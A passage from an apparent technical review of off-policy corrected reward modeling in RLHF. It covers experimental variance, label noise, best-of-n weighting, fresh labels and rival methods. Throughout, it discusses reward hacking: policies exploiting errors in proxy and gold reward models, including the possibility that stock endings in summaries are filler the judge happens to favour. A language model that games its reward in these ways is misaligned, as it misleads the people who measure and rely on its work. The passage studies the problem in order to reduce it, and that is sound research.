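| Main results, three runs | 62.9% ± 2.7 | 71.4% ± 2.9 | 73.6% ± 1.7 |
| Ablation of the method, one run | 59.6% | 68.6% | 71.7% |
| Sweep of the weight settings, one run | 64.4% | 74.4% | |

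Comparing results across these experiments would be misleading. OCRM's 74.4% is 14.8 points above PPO's 59.6%, but the difference between the two PPO runs accounts for about 5 of those points.

The two single runs may be part of the three-run average, but this is a guess because the paper doesn't identify its runs. If they are, the third run must have scored about 64.7% with PPO and 71.2% with one correction. The standard deviation would then be about 2.9 for both methods, close to the published 2.7 and 2.9. The gains from one correction would be 9.0, 10.0 and 6.5 points, which vary less than the win rates do. This would make sense if PPO and OCRM share an SFT policy and a set of labelled pairs within each run. The SFT policies differ a lot, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points.

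To judge the ablations, we need to know how much the results vary when the SFT policy and the pairs stay the same. The sweep of weight settings gives a rough estimate, since most of its five OCRM runs had almost equal weights. The five runs' win rates have a standard deviation of 1.9 points. If all of that variation is chance, two single runs would have to differ by more than about 5 points for us to rule out luck with 95% confidence, or by nearly 8 points if we allow for estimating the spread from only five runs.

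In the ablation, OCRM's gains of 9.0 and 12.1 points over PPO pass the stricter test, and the 7.9-point gain from moving the KL reference barely passes it. The additional gains of 1.1 to 4.2 points from the new reward models fail both tests. With this much noise, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 4.2 points would require about five runs of each method, and a difference of 1.1 points would require about 50 runs of each.

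The choice of test prompts also adds noise. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* appears to use 512 evaluation prompts, so a win rate near 60% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, even for a fixed policy. Its OCRM results are from single runs, so they are also uncertain because results vary between training runs.

### More or fewer labelled pairs

Importance weighting increases the variance of an estimate, so it should work less well when data are scarce. Ackermann and colleagues tested this with datasets of about 25,000 to 200,000 pairs. The win rate of OCRM with one correction fell gradually as the datasets got smaller, but it stayed above PPO's. With little data, methods that train the policy directly on the pairs, such as DPO, did better than those that use reinforcement learning.

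These runs provide little evidence about how weighting copes with scarce data, because nearly equal weights barely reduce the effective sample size. Raw weights would demand more data, but dataset size has only a modest effect on how much drift they can handle. By the e^KL rule, cutting the dataset from 278,496 pairs to 25,000 lowers that limit from about 6.3 nats to 5.1.

More data may also leave less for a correction to fix. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Qwen 2.5 1.5B reached a win rate of 66.9% on summaries using ordinary Dr.GRPO and about 116,000 pairs. With five times as many pairs it reached 94.5%, and with ten and twenty times as many it stayed between 94% and 96%. The larger datasets had one run each. In the OCRM paper, the same language model reached 80.5% with PPO and 89.6% with OCRM, using 278,496 pairs and the same gold model. The algorithms differ, so the figures aren't strictly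 comparable, but a policy that already wins 94.5% of its comparisons can gain at most 5.5 points from a correction, less than the 9.1 points by which OCRM beat PPO.

If the misspecification argument is right, ordinary training should remain at a disadvantage even with unlimited data. These results don't refute that, because gold scores could still differ when the win rate is close to 100%. But they suggest that much of the damage in this setup came from having too few pairs.

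### Round length and the KL penalty

OCRM did worse with shorter rounds, especially those of only 10,000 samples. This fits Ackermann and colleagues' suspicion that the value network recovers too slowly. The network needs 20,000 samples to recover, which is a fifth of a 100,000-sample round but twice as long as a 10,000-sample round.

The best interval, 100,000 samples, was also the longest tested on language models, so an even longer one might work better. The paper recommends continuing each round until the policy has converged on the current reward model. It notes that shorter rounds can be better when the total training budget is small, since runs with shorter rounds were ahead early in training.

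The strength of the KL penalty, β, matters because PPO might do as well as OCRM if a weaker penalty let it move further from the reference policy. Ackermann and colleagues trained PPO with β at 0.05 (the default), 0.03, 0.01, 0.003 and 0.001. PPO's gold score was highest at 0.03, but still below that of OCRM with two corrections. OCRM also had the higher gold score at the same KL divergence. Ackermann and colleagues did not tune β for OCRM, so its best score could be higher still.

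This comparison is reasonably fair to PPO. With a fixed reward model, three rounds at β = 0.05 have the same theoretical optimum as one long round at about 0.017, and the sweep includes values above and below that. But the comparison doesn't show that the new reward models were responsible for OCRM's lead. In the follow-up on reference resets, no constant penalty matched the resets either, even though those runs kept the same reward model throughout.

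The sweep covers only Pythia 1B on summaries. Pythia 2.8B used the same default of 0.05, while Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Pythia 6.9B used 0.1. Some of those baselines might have improved with tuning, which would change OCRM's apparent gains over them.

### A different judge

Ackermann and colleagues repeated the summarization experiment with GPT-4.1 Nano in place of the gold reward model. They showed it a Reddit post and two summaries and asked it to choose the one that captured the content better, even if neither was good. Because it slightly favoured whichever summary came first, they evaluated each pair in both orders and counted a tie if the answers differed. They mention this precaution only for the evaluation, so the training labels may contain some of the bias.

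| Source of labels and judgements | SFT policy | PPO | OCRM, m = 2 | OCRM, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork gold model, three runs | 17.8% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano, one run | 30.1% | 57.0% | 62.9% | 70.4% |

With GPT-4.1 Nano, two corrections raised the win rate by 13.4 points, slightly more than with Skywork, the gold model. This is evidence that the gain isn't specific to Skywork. GPT-4.1 Nano is also more like a human annotator in that it compares two texts directly, and its choices don't have to be consistent with a single score per response, whereas the gold model's always are. The paper doesn't specify how ties count toward the win rate, so the exact size of the gain is hard to interpret.

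The experiment replaces the judge, but the new judge again both labels the training pairs and grades the policy. To see what this hides, write the gold score of a response as

G = H + B,

where H is the score that people would give and B is the gold model's own error. The proxy learns to predict G, so a more accurate proxy also predicts B more accurately. If OCRM raises G by 1.2 points, H may have risen by 1.2, or by 0.3 with B making up the rest. H could even have fallen.

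This problem may be worse for OCRM than for PPO. The gold model is itself a trained reward model, and it too may be less reliable on unusual text. Because OCRM's policy can move further from the SFT policy, it can find more of the gold model's errors, which the experiment would count as improvements.

Both OCRM summaries shown in the paper end with a stock request, a polite one in the summary about the dog and "Help/advice" in the other. Neither human-written reference has one. These endings may be filler that the gold model happens to score highly, though two examples are too few to tell.

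The better test is to have a judge that took no part in the training grade the finished policies. *Mitigating Reward Hacking* did this for policies trained on Skywork's labels, but it didn't include any OCRM policies. Its results still indicate how much the judge can matter:

| Judge | Dr.GRPO | SignCert-PO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 21.0% | 60.0% | 39.0 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 28.6% | 78.5% | 49.9 |
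| Gemma-3-27B-it | 13.3% | 43.7% | 30.4 |

Gemma ranked the five training methods it graded in the same order as Skywork. But the gaps between methods in this table changed by up to about a quarter, and the gap between two of the other methods halved, from 6.6 to 3.2 points. With a different judge, OCRM's lead of about 10 points over PPO on summaries would probably remain, but the 3-point leads on chatbot answers might disappear.

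### Noisy labels

The gold model's labels never contradict one another, but human annotators typically agree with each other 60% to 75% of the time, according to Coste and colleagues.

Label noise does more harm when the weights are large, because they concentrate training on a few pairs. Suppose a quarter of the labels are wrong and the reward model has to learn which of two styles people prefer. If 100 equally weighted pairs compare the two styles, the chance that at least half of their labels are wrong is less than one in a million. If the weights reduce those 100 pairs to the equivalent of 4, the chance is about 26%. The main OCRM experiments avoid this problem only because their settings barely reweight the pairs.

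Label noise can also change which remedies work. Coste and colleagues trained policies with PPO on the average score of several reward models. The best KL penalty for this method was 0.01 with clean labels and 0.1 with a quarter of the labels flipped. Methods that penalized disagreement between the reward models still did best at 0.01, even with the flipped labels. In theory, three full rounds of OCRM would give the same policy as training on the average of its three reward models, so OCRM might also need a stronger penalty with human labels. Nobody has published a test of that.

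Noisy labels make it harder for the reward model to fit every pair, which could also give the weights more influence. It is unknown which effect would be larger with real annotators.

### Pairs from unknown or mixed sources

Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only if they know which policy wrote each labelled response. Their data are unusually uniform. They merged AlpacaFarm's separate splits for supervised training, reward modeling and reinforcement learning, so the prompts came from the same source at every stage.

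Preference datasets are often less tidy, like Stiennon and colleagues' mixture of generated and human-written summaries. If a share λ_k of the pairs comes from source k, which writes a given pair with probability q_k, the denominator of the weight should be

λ₁q₁ + λ₂q₂ + … + λ_K q_K.

Someone who has kept all the old policies can calculate this, but has to run each one on every pair. No model can give the true probability that a person would write a particular summary, and companies often don't release the probabilities from their commercial models. Using the SFT policy's probability instead can produce large errors. If a certain kind of pair is 1,000 times as common in the data as it would be under the SFT policy, its weight will be 1,000 times too large.

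Even with one known source, the sampling temperature can differ between the labelled pairs and PPO training. Ackermann and colleagues sampled the labelled pairs at temperature 1.0, but PPO generated its training responses at 0.7, which makes likely tokens even more likely. The reward model therefore scores a narrower range of text than it was trained on, even before the first policy update. OCRM ignores this difference in the first round, when it sets every weight to 1. The paper doesn't state which temperature is used to calculate the later weights. The choice hardly matters here because the weights are so close to equal, but it could matter with raw weights.

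### Longer responses

Even the chatbot answers in the OCRM experiments are at most a paragraph long. Long responses make weighting harder because the KL divergence adds up over tokens. The table applies the e^KL rule to a policy that has drifted by 0.1 nats per token.

| Tokens per response | KL divergence for a pair | Pairs needed for raw weights |
|---|---|---|
| 53 | 10.6 nats | about 40,000 |
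| 106 | 21.2 nats | about 1.6 billion |
| 500 | 100 nats | about 3 × 10⁴³ |
| 1,000 | 200 nats | about 7 × 10⁸⁶ |

A drift of 0.1 nats per token is mild. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Dr.GRPO's gold score with Pythia 1B peaked at a divergence of about 100 nats on summaries of no more than 53 tokens, or nearly 2 nats per token.

Flattening makes long responses manageable, but the same exponent has a different effect at each length. An exponent of 0.001 gives exactly the geometric mean over tokens for a 1,000-token answer, but is far below the exponent that would do so for a 106-token answer. Settings that worked on short summaries therefore can't simply be reused for long responses. OCRM gained less on chatbot answers than on summaries, but the tasks differ in too many ways to attribute the difference to length.

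### Larger models

The largest reward model that Ackermann and colleagues corrected has 2.8 billion parameters, because they used a smaller reward model with their 6.9-billion-parameter policy. *Mitigating Reward Hacking* reports what seems to be the only later published test of OCRM, which went back to Pythia 1B.

That paper did train larger policies with SignCert-PO, the modified policy update. The advantage over Dr.GRPO fell from 39.0 points with Pythia 1B to 8.4 with Pythia 2.8B, and was 1.7 in a single run with Pythia 6.9B, where Dr.GRPO already won 87.3% of its comparisons. The larger policies also had a different judge, GPT-4.1 Nano, so model size isn't the only possible reason for the drop. SignCert-PO and OCRM work differently, but both can help only where the ordinary reward model misleads the policy. If that happens less with larger models, OCRM's gain should shrink too, although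 its own results up to 6.9 billion parameters show no such trend.

Testing this would require a stronger gold model, because the judge has to be more capable than the proxy. *Mitigating Reward Hacking* gives this as the reason for changing judges at 2.8 billion parameters.

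## What can be said about best-of-n selection?

OCRM's language-model results all come from policies trained with PPO or GRPO. Best-of-n selection would be a simpler test because the policy stays fixed and the proxy reward model is only used to pick among n responses. Two reward models can be compared on the same responses, so any difference in gold score comes from which responses are selected. This would also avoid the confounds that PPO introduces through resetting the value network, moving the KL reference and tuning the optimizer.

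Ackermann and colleagues report no best-of-n results. A brief literature search found no study that compares reweighted and unweighted reward models using best-of-n selection, though one may exist.

### The nearest evidence

Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) compared weighted and unweighted reward models directly in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*. They trained a model with half a billion parameters on 155,577 comparisons by users of Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. They wanted it to do well on science, mathematics and coding, so they set aside 6,796 carefully labelled comparisons on those subjects and weighted the Arena data to lower the model's loss on that set. On another 6,796 comparisons, the weighted model's loss was 0.578, 15% lower than the unweighted model's. The unweighted model's loss must therefore have been about 0.68, barely better than the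 0.69 it would get by giving every response the same score.

The weighted and unweighted models used matching random seeds, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The result shows that weights can substantially affect a pretrained reward model, at least with early stopping, whereas their effect faded in Byrd and Lipton's long training runs. But these weights came from labelled examples of the target domain, and OCRM has no such examples. The weights may also have helped by discounting careless or fake votes, which a gold model's labels don't contain. The experiment measured loss, and a lower loss doesn't guarantee better selections.

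*LRHP* (2024) uses best-of-n to evaluate reward models trained on selected preference pairs. Selecting pairs amounts to giving some a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0. These reward models chose better responses than ones trained on randomly selected pairs. However, the selection was based on a learned representation of the preference behind each pair, not on how likely a policy was to write the responses.

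### The weights for best-of-n

Best-of-n changes the distribution of outputs without any training, and we can calculate the change exactly. For a given response, let u be the share of the base policy's responses to the same prompt that the proxy scores lower. The response wins if the other n − 1 draws all score lower, which has probability u^(n−1), and it could be any one of the n draws. Best-of-n therefore makes it

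w = n · u^(n−1)

times as likely as it was under the base policy. With n = 16, a response at the 90th percentile becomes 3.3 times as likely, while one at the median becomes about 2,000 times less likely. The weight never exceeds n.

This formula assumes that the draws are independent and that no two responses have the same score. OCRM's labelled pairs meet the first assumption because the SFT policy generated each response separately. Ties should be rare unless the policy generates the same response twice, which is more likely when responses are very short.

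Under the base policy, u is uniform between 0 and 1. The average of w is 1 and the average of w² is n²/(2n − 1), so the effective sample size is (2n − 1)/n² times the number of responses. For a pair of independent responses, the weights multiply, so this fraction is squared. The KL divergence is the average of log w over the selected responses, which gives the usual formula, log n − (n − 1)/n.

The table applies these formulas to a dataset of 278,496 pairs, the same size as OCRM's. The figures are calculations, not published measurements.

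| n | KL divergence per response | Largest weight for a pair | Effective share of responses | Effective number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 nats | 16 | 44% | 53,300 |
| 16 | 1.84 nats | 256 | 12% | 4,080 |
| 64 | 3.17 nats | 4,096 | 3.1% | 270 |
| 12,500 | 8.43 nats | 156 million | 0.016% | below 1 |

Raw weights are practical at n = 4 and probably at n = 16. At n = 64, the dataset is worth only 270 equally weighted pairs. The weights are useless in the last row, which is the largest n that Coste and colleagues tested. PPO moves much further in KL divergence. One of OCRM's plots extends to 80 nats, and most of Coste and colleagues' PPO runs ended below 150. But Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same progress, so this comparison exaggerates the difference in optimization.

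OCRM's error bound assumes that the weights have an upper limit. Best-of-n also satisfies this assumption, because the largest weight for a pair is n². The bound's second term therefore stays below the largest possible loss up to n = 13.

Flattening has a simple meaning here. Raising u^(n−1) to the power η gives u^(η(n−1)), which is proportional to the weight for best-of-m with

m = 1 + η(n − 1).

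Raising the best-of-64 weights to the power of 0.001, the exponent OCRM uses, turns them into the weights for best-of-1.06, which is almost no selection. An exponent of 0.24 would give the weights for best-of-16 and increase the effective number of pairs from 270 with the unmodified best-of-64 weights to about 4,080.

### Are these the right pairs to emphasize?

The case for reweighting is less obvious in best-of-n than in PPO. Every candidate comes from the SFT policy, so the reward model only scores the kind of text it was trained on. Reweighting could still help if the reward model is misspecified, by improving its ranking of good responses in exchange for more errors among poor ones.

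The product of two weights describes a pair in which each response won a separate best-of-n draw. But best-of-n selection depends on comparisons within a single set of n candidates, especially between the top two. The weight for a pair being the top two of n is n(n − 1)/2 · v^(n−2), where v is the lower of the pair's two quantiles. The effective share of pairs is then 4(2n − 3)/[n²(n − 1)], or about 540 pairs at n = 64. This is twice as many as with the product of weights, but still few.

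Weights for best-of-n nearly ignore pairs that contrast a middling response with a poor one. Heavy weighting could therefore make the proxy more likely to give a terrible response the highest score. Even occasional errors of this kind may do more damage than confusing the best response with the second best.

The quantiles can also be biased. If the old proxy has memorized some of its training pairs, it will score the winners too high and the losers too low, so the weights will partly reflect the labels. Researchers could avoid this by splitting the data in half and using a proxy trained on one half to calculate the weights for the other.

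Building the training pairs from best-of-N draws is another way to get more comparisons involving good responses. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) analyses datasets in which an oracle picks the best of N responses, and the rejected response is a random one of the others or the worst. The chosen responses then follow the same formula, N · u^(N−1), except that u is the quantile in the oracle's ranking. This method requires judgements on new sets of responses, so it doesn't show whether reweighting old pairs works.

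### How researchers run best-of-n comparisons

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) provides a typical example. It tested reward models that predict both the average and the uncertainty of a response's reward. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote 64 responses to each of 500 held-out prompts at temperature 1.0, and UltraRM-13b served as the gold reward model. Each 3-billion-parameter proxy reward model then picked the best of N responses, for N from 1 to 64, and the researchers averaged the gold scores of its picks.

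The proxies in this comparison learned from human annotators' choices in the MultiPref dataset. UltraRM-13b didn't label those pairs, so these proxies had less opportunity to learn its particular errors than OCRM's proxies had with Skywork's.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) controls the comparison more tightly. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and every reward model chose from these same sets. The experiment covers 50 random seeds, which is feasible because it trains only the last layer of each reward model. Two judges, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, graded the choices. The paper reports the improvement over a baseline reward model divided by the baseline's improvement over a random choice. A value of 0.1 means the new reward model improves on a random choice by 10% more than the baseline does, whatever units the judge uses.

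A best-of-n test should sample its candidates from the SFT policy at temperature 1.0, like the labelled pairs. At OCRM's evaluation temperature of 0.01, the n responses would be nearly identical, and the reward model would have almost nothing to choose between.

A large pool also gives more than one estimate per prompt. In a pool of M responses, the response that the proxy ranks k-th from the bottom has probability C(k − 1, n − 1)/C(M, n) of being the top-ranked response in a random draw of n, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Weighting each response's gold score by this probability and adding the results gives the average over every possible draw. The estimate is noisiest when n = M, because only one draw is possible.

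### A comparison that would isolate the weights

The simplest experiment is to train two reward models on OCRM's pairs, one with the weights for best-of-4 and one with equal weights. Both start from the same parameters and train on the pairs in the same order for the same number of steps. The weights should average 1, because otherwise they would also change the effective learning rate. Each model then selects responses from the same pool. The gold model grades the selections, and so does a second judge that labelled none of the pairs.

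If the weighted reward model did worse than the unweighted model trained on all the pairs, a third model, trained without weights on a random 53,300 pairs, would help explain why. If the weighted model beat this third model, the weights would be emphasizing useful comparisons, but the benefit would be too small to make up for the reduction in effective data.

The shared pool makes the comparison precise. Suppose there are 1,000 prompts, the two models choose different responses on 30% of them, and the gold scores of those choices differ with a standard deviation of 3 points. The standard error of the average difference would then be 0.05 points, much smaller than the 1.34 points that OCRM with two corrections gained over PPO in a single run. This standard error reflects only variation from the choice of prompts and responses, so the experimenters would still need to repeat the reward-model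 training with several seeds.

A best-of-n comparison would take a moderate amount of compute, about 70 GPU hours, which is close to the 73 needed for a single PPO run. Coste and colleagues used about 700 A100 GPU hours to generate and score 12,500 responses for each of 1,000 prompts. At that rate, 256 responses per prompt would take about 14 GPU hours. Training five weighted and five unweighted reward models at OCRM's speed would take another 56.

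Estimating the quantiles for the training pairs takes more compute because it requires extra responses to the training prompts, though no extra labels. Sixteen responses per pair should be enough for n = 4 and would take up to 250 GPU hours. A larger n requires a finer estimate and therefore more responses. Ten runs of OCRM with one correction would take about 580 GPU hours.

### Would the result carry over to PPO?

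A reward model that makes better best-of-n selections doesn't necessarily produce a better PPO policy. Three of Fang and colleagues' baselines performed similarly in best-of-n: a Bradley-Terry model trained on the share of annotators who preferred each response, one trained on majority votes, and a model that also predicted variance. In PPO, performance with the last two quickly declined, which the researchers attribute to reward hacking.

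Part of the reason may be that best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning, as *LRHP* points out, also needs accurate margins between responses. PPO also reaches text that the SFT policy would almost never write, and a reward model's errors on that text may not show up in a best-of-n test.

A second best-of-n test could get closer to OCRM's setting. Researchers could freeze the PPO policy after 100,000 samples, when OCRM first retrains its reward model, and draw candidate responses from it. The original reward model, one retrained without weights and OCRM's weighted one would then each choose from the same candidates. This would test the reward models on text that has already drifted, without the later changes to the policy. With weights as flat as OCRM's, the two retrained models should disagree about as often as two unweighted models trained with different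 seeds.

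## How does correction compare with fresh labels and other remedies?

Off-policy correction avoids the need to pay for new labels. Ackermann and colleagues note that people could instead compare responses sampled from the current policy, but they consider this too costly and slow. Reweighting the old pairs could therefore be worthwhile even if it helps less than new labels would. To find out how much less, we need to compare the two gains.

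### The share of the gap closed

One way to make this comparison uses three final gold scores:

(corrected − uncorrected) / (ceiling − uncorrected).

The ceiling can come from either of two training runs. In a fresh-label run, the gold model compares new pairs of responses from the current policy, and a reward model trained on those comparisons replaces the weighted one. In a gold-reward run, the policy trains directly on the gold model's scores rather than a proxy's. Comparing correction with the fresh-label run shows how much of the benefit of new labels it provides without collecting any, while the gold-reward run shows how much of the damage from an imperfect proxy it repairs.

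The share doesn't change if we add 5 to every gold score or double them all, so it doesn't matter that gold scores have no meaningful zero. The scores in this example are invented.

| Training run | Final gold score |
|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −9.0 |
| Uncorrected, with a moving KL reference | −8.2 |
| Corrected, with a moving KL reference | −8.0 |
| Fresh labels, with a moving KL reference | −6.0 |
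| Gold reward, with a moving KL reference | −4.0 |

Compared with the first row, the corrected run closes 33% of the gap to fresh labels and 20% of the gap to the gold reward. But most of its gain comes from moving the KL reference, as in OCRM's ablation. The second row is the fairer baseline because it also moves the reference, as do all the runs below it. Compared with that row, the corrected run closes only 9% of the gap to fresh labels and 5% of the gap to the gold reward.

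This measure is stricter than the ratio Wen and colleagues used to grade proxies, which starts from the untrained policy. If the untrained policy scored −14, their ratio would be 0.5 for the uncorrected run in the first row and 0.6 for the corrected one, so most of the 0.6 would come from ordinary training.

Random variation can make the share useless when the gap is small. If the ceiling is half a point above the baseline and repeated runs differ by half a point, the share could be negative or more than 100%.

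Ackermann and colleagues report neither ceiling, so nobody can calculate from their figures what share of the gap correction closes. In their ablation, OCRM with two corrections raised the gold score from −8.62 to −7.28. That would be 83% of the gap if the ceiling were −7, but only 24% if it were −3. Measuring the fresh-label ceiling would have taken fairly little work because the gold model could also have labelled the new pairs.

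### What fresh labels achieve

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already describes an online version of RLHF that keeps gathering comparisons and periodically retrains the reward model. Fresh labels have a large statistical advantage over reweighting once the policy has moved far. A thousand new pairs from the current policy count as a thousand pairs at any distance, while the number of old pairs needed with raw weights grows exponentially with the KL divergence.

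*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) provides the closest substitute for the missing upper bound. In each of its four rounds, the latest policy generated new pairs, a gold model labelled them, and a new proxy reward model was trained on the labels. The setup differs from OCRM's in almost every detail.

| | OCRM's main experiments | Wolf and colleagues |
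|---|---|---|
| Policy | 1 to 6.9 billion parameters | 410 million parameters |
| Proxy reward model | 1 to 2.8 billion parameters | 70 or 160 million parameters |
| Gold reward model | 8 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
| Labelled pairs | 278,496, all at the start | 1,000 new pairs per round |
| KL penalty β | 0.05 or 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Runs per setting | mostly one | eight, or four in one case |

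With only the first 1,000 pairs, the policy overoptimized severely, and its gold score became negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence. The improvement slowed after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four. Wolf and colleagues present the gold scores as curves and don't include a policy trained on the gold reward, so their experiments don't provide a share either.

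Of the three tested ways to use the labels, training on all the pairs collected so far worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. However, the reward model trained this way had 4,000 pairs in the last round and only 1,000 in the first, so some of the gain may come from having more data.

Training on only the newest 1,000 pairs gives cleaner evidence. The number of pairs stays the same and the policy restarts from the SFT policy each round, so the main difference is which policy wrote the pairs. This version also prevented the collapse, which supports OCRM's premise that a reward model should fit the text the policy now writes. A random sample of old and new pairs, again with the total held constant, did slightly better than the newest pairs alone.

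Wolf and colleagues also measured the discrepancy between the distributions of proxy and gold scores, after rescaling both to the same average and spread. The discrepancy fell over the rounds but grew again at high KL divergence. A small discrepancy doesn't guarantee good rankings, because a proxy could match the gold distribution exactly while giving every score to the wrong response.

### When retraining comes too late

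Wolf and colleagues got their best results by restarting each round from the SFT policy, whereas OCRM continues from the current policy. When they continued from the latest policy, using a sample of all the labels, the average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds.

The difference probably depends on when the new reward model is introduced. Wolf and colleagues used a KL penalty hundreds of times weaker than OCRM's, and their policies had already overoptimized by the end of a round. Prolonged training had also made the policy's outputs less varied, so reinforcement learning had fewer alternatives to reinforce. In OCRM's main experiments, the gold score had only levelled off when the reward model was first corrected. The penalties aren't directly comparable because the reward scales differ, but the contrast suggests that a better reward model can't easily repair a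 policy that has already collapsed.

A compromise was to start each round from a weighted average of the previous round's initial and final parameters. Results improved steadily on average, but the most overoptimized runs didn't recover, and the method didn't beat restarting from the SFT policy.

Repeated retraining also may not converge. Wolf and colleagues relate it to performative prediction, the study of models whose use changes the data they must predict. A reward model is stable if retraining it on the outputs of the policy it produces gives the same reward model. Known convergence guarantees require small changes in the reward model to cause only small changes in those outputs, and PPO generally doesn't satisfy this condition. OCRM with exact weights would imitate the same retraining loop, so it may not converge either.

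### Made-up labels for real outputs

Reward Learning on Policy (RLP) tries to get the benefit of new pairs without new human labels. Lang, Huang and Li (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, describe two versions, and the better one, RLP-SPG, generates synthetic preferences:

1. After ordinary PPO, the policy writes ten responses to each prompt.
2. A smaller language model groups the responses that have the same meaning.
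3. If the largest group contains at least half of the responses, the one in it with the highest score from the old reward model becomes the chosen response. A random response from another group becomes the rejected one.
4. A new reward model trains on the original pairs and the synthetic ones, and a new policy trains against it, starting from the SFT policy.

On AlpacaFarm, LLaMA-7B's win rate against text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, rose from 46.8% with PPO to 50.2% with RLP-SPG. With human-labelled training data and human judges, it rose from 55.1% to 57.4%, which is valuable evidence because it doesn't depend on a model's judgment. But a win rate near 50% on AlpacaFarm's 805 test prompts has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so chance could explain gains of this size. RLP-SPG also won on two smaller benchmarks, by about three prompts out of 100 on one and four out of 80 on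 the other.

The synthetic labels agreed with AlpacaFarm's simulated annotator only 59% of the time, compared with 56% when the old reward model ranked two responses and 52% when the policy judged its own responses. If the errors were random, detecting a slight preference would take about 31 times as many synthetic labels as correct ones.

The errors probably aren't random, either. The method assumes that the policy's most common answer is the best and uses the old reward model to pick an example of it. Once a policy has learned to exploit the reward model, most of its responses may contain the exploit, and the method would then label such a response as preferred. The chosen responses were also longer on average (510 characters compared with 449), which could teach the new reward model to favour length.

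Ackermann and colleagues compared OCRM with RLP-SPG and two methods that train the policy directly on the labelled pairs. The table shows gold-judged win rates in percent.

| Task and policy | DPO | WPO | RLP-SPG | PPO or GRPO | OCRM, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 43.7 ± 0.7 | 47.0 ± 2.2 | 57.1 ± 9.7 | 62.9 ± 2.7 | 73.6 ± 1.7 |
| TL;DR, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1 | 77.1 | 72.8 | 80.5 | 89.6 |
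| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8 | 64.5 | no run | 47.3 | 75.4 |
| TL;DR, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3 | 71.5 | no run | 64.9 | 79.8 |
| AlpacaFarm, Pythia 1B | 12.4 | 10.9 | 23.6 | 21.3 | 24.5 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6 | 64.5 | 60.8 | 66.1 | 69.5 |

RLP-SPG did worse than PPO in three of four comparisons, whereas Lang and colleagues found that it beat PPO on every benchmark. On summaries with Pythia 1B, its three runs varied so much that its average is only about one standard error below PPO's. OCRM with one correction reached 71.4% on the same number of samples. Even this 14-point lead over RLP-SPG could be chance, since each method had only three runs.

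The two papers' results may differ for several reasons. Ackermann and colleagues wrote their own version of RLP-SPG because they couldn't find a public one, although the abstract of Lang and colleagues' paper links to code. They accepted groups of four responses instead of five and used a larger model for the grouping, and they say both changes helped slightly. Their language models were much smaller than LLaMA-7B, and on summaries they trained RLP-SPG on 200,000 samples but PPO on 300,000. The table is therefore weak evidence against the original RLP-SPG.

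### Training on the pairs directly

DPO has no separate reward model to go out of date. Its loss for a pair is

−log σ(β log[π_now(a_w)/π_SFT(a_w)] − β log[π_now(a_l)/π_SFT(a_l)]).

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with β times a log probability ratio in place of each score. The policy learns to make chosen responses relatively more likely than rejected ones. It never generates responses during training, which saves most of the time PPO needs, but the old pairs still grow less similar to the responses it would generate.

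Weighted preference optimization (WPO) multiplies each pair's loss by the current policy's probabilities for the two responses, but doesn't divide by the SFT policy's probabilities. Ackermann and colleagues point out that this is a proper off-policy correction only if the SFT policy gives every response the same probability.

Suppose one response has a probability of 0.01 under both the policy that generated the data and the current policy, while another's probability has risen from 0.0001 to 0.001. Importance weighting gives the second response 10 times the weight of the first because its probability has grown tenfold. WPO instead gives the first response 10 times the weight of the second. The first response was already common in the data, so WPO counts its frequency twice.

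Computing the proper ratio would take almost no extra computation in DPO because the loss already contains the log probability ratios for both responses. Adding them and taking the exponential gives the importance weight, which the training code could update at every step instead of once every 100,000 samples. Ackermann and colleagues give this version of the loss but don't report training with it. It would still need flattened or capped weights, since raw weights become as extreme in DPO as in reward modelling.

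WPO made little difference overall. Its win rate was lower than DPO's in three of the six comparisons, and the average difference was 0.1 points, although Ackermann and colleagues describe WPO as a consistent improvement on DPO in their experiments. This result isn't evidence against importance weighting, because WPO uses different weights.

With Pythia 2.8B, the two direct methods, DPO and WPO, beat plain PPO by about 17 points, but that PPO result was unusually poor. OCRM reached 63.4% with one correction, slightly below both, and beat them only after a second correction. DPO and WPO also beat GRPO with Pythia 6.9B, where GRPO used a reward model with only 1 billion parameters. With Pythia 1B, PPO was clearly better on summaries, and DPO didn't improve on the SFT policy on chatbot answers.

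OCRM with two corrections had the highest win rate in every row. On summaries, its lead over the better direct method fell from 26.6 points with Pythia 1B to 8.3 with Pythia 6.9B. On chatbot answers with Qwen, it beat DPO by only 1.9 points in single runs, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Ackermann and colleagues trained DPO and WPO on 100,000 summarization pairs, about 36% of those available, and stopped there because longer training made both methods worse. They also tried four values of β for both methods on this task with Pythia 1B, so these baselines had more tuning than OCRM did.

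### Several reward models instead of one

Ensembles also use only the old labels. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on identical pairs, varying only the random seed. The seed changed the starting parameters of the final scoring layer and the order of the data. They combined the scores in three ways:

- Mean optimization uses the average of the five scores.
- Worst-case optimization uses the lowest score.
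- Uncertainty-weighted optimization subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average.

The last two make it harder for the policy to benefit from one reward model's mistake. If four reward models give a response a score of 1 and the fifth mistakenly gives it 11, the average is 3 but the lowest score is still 1.

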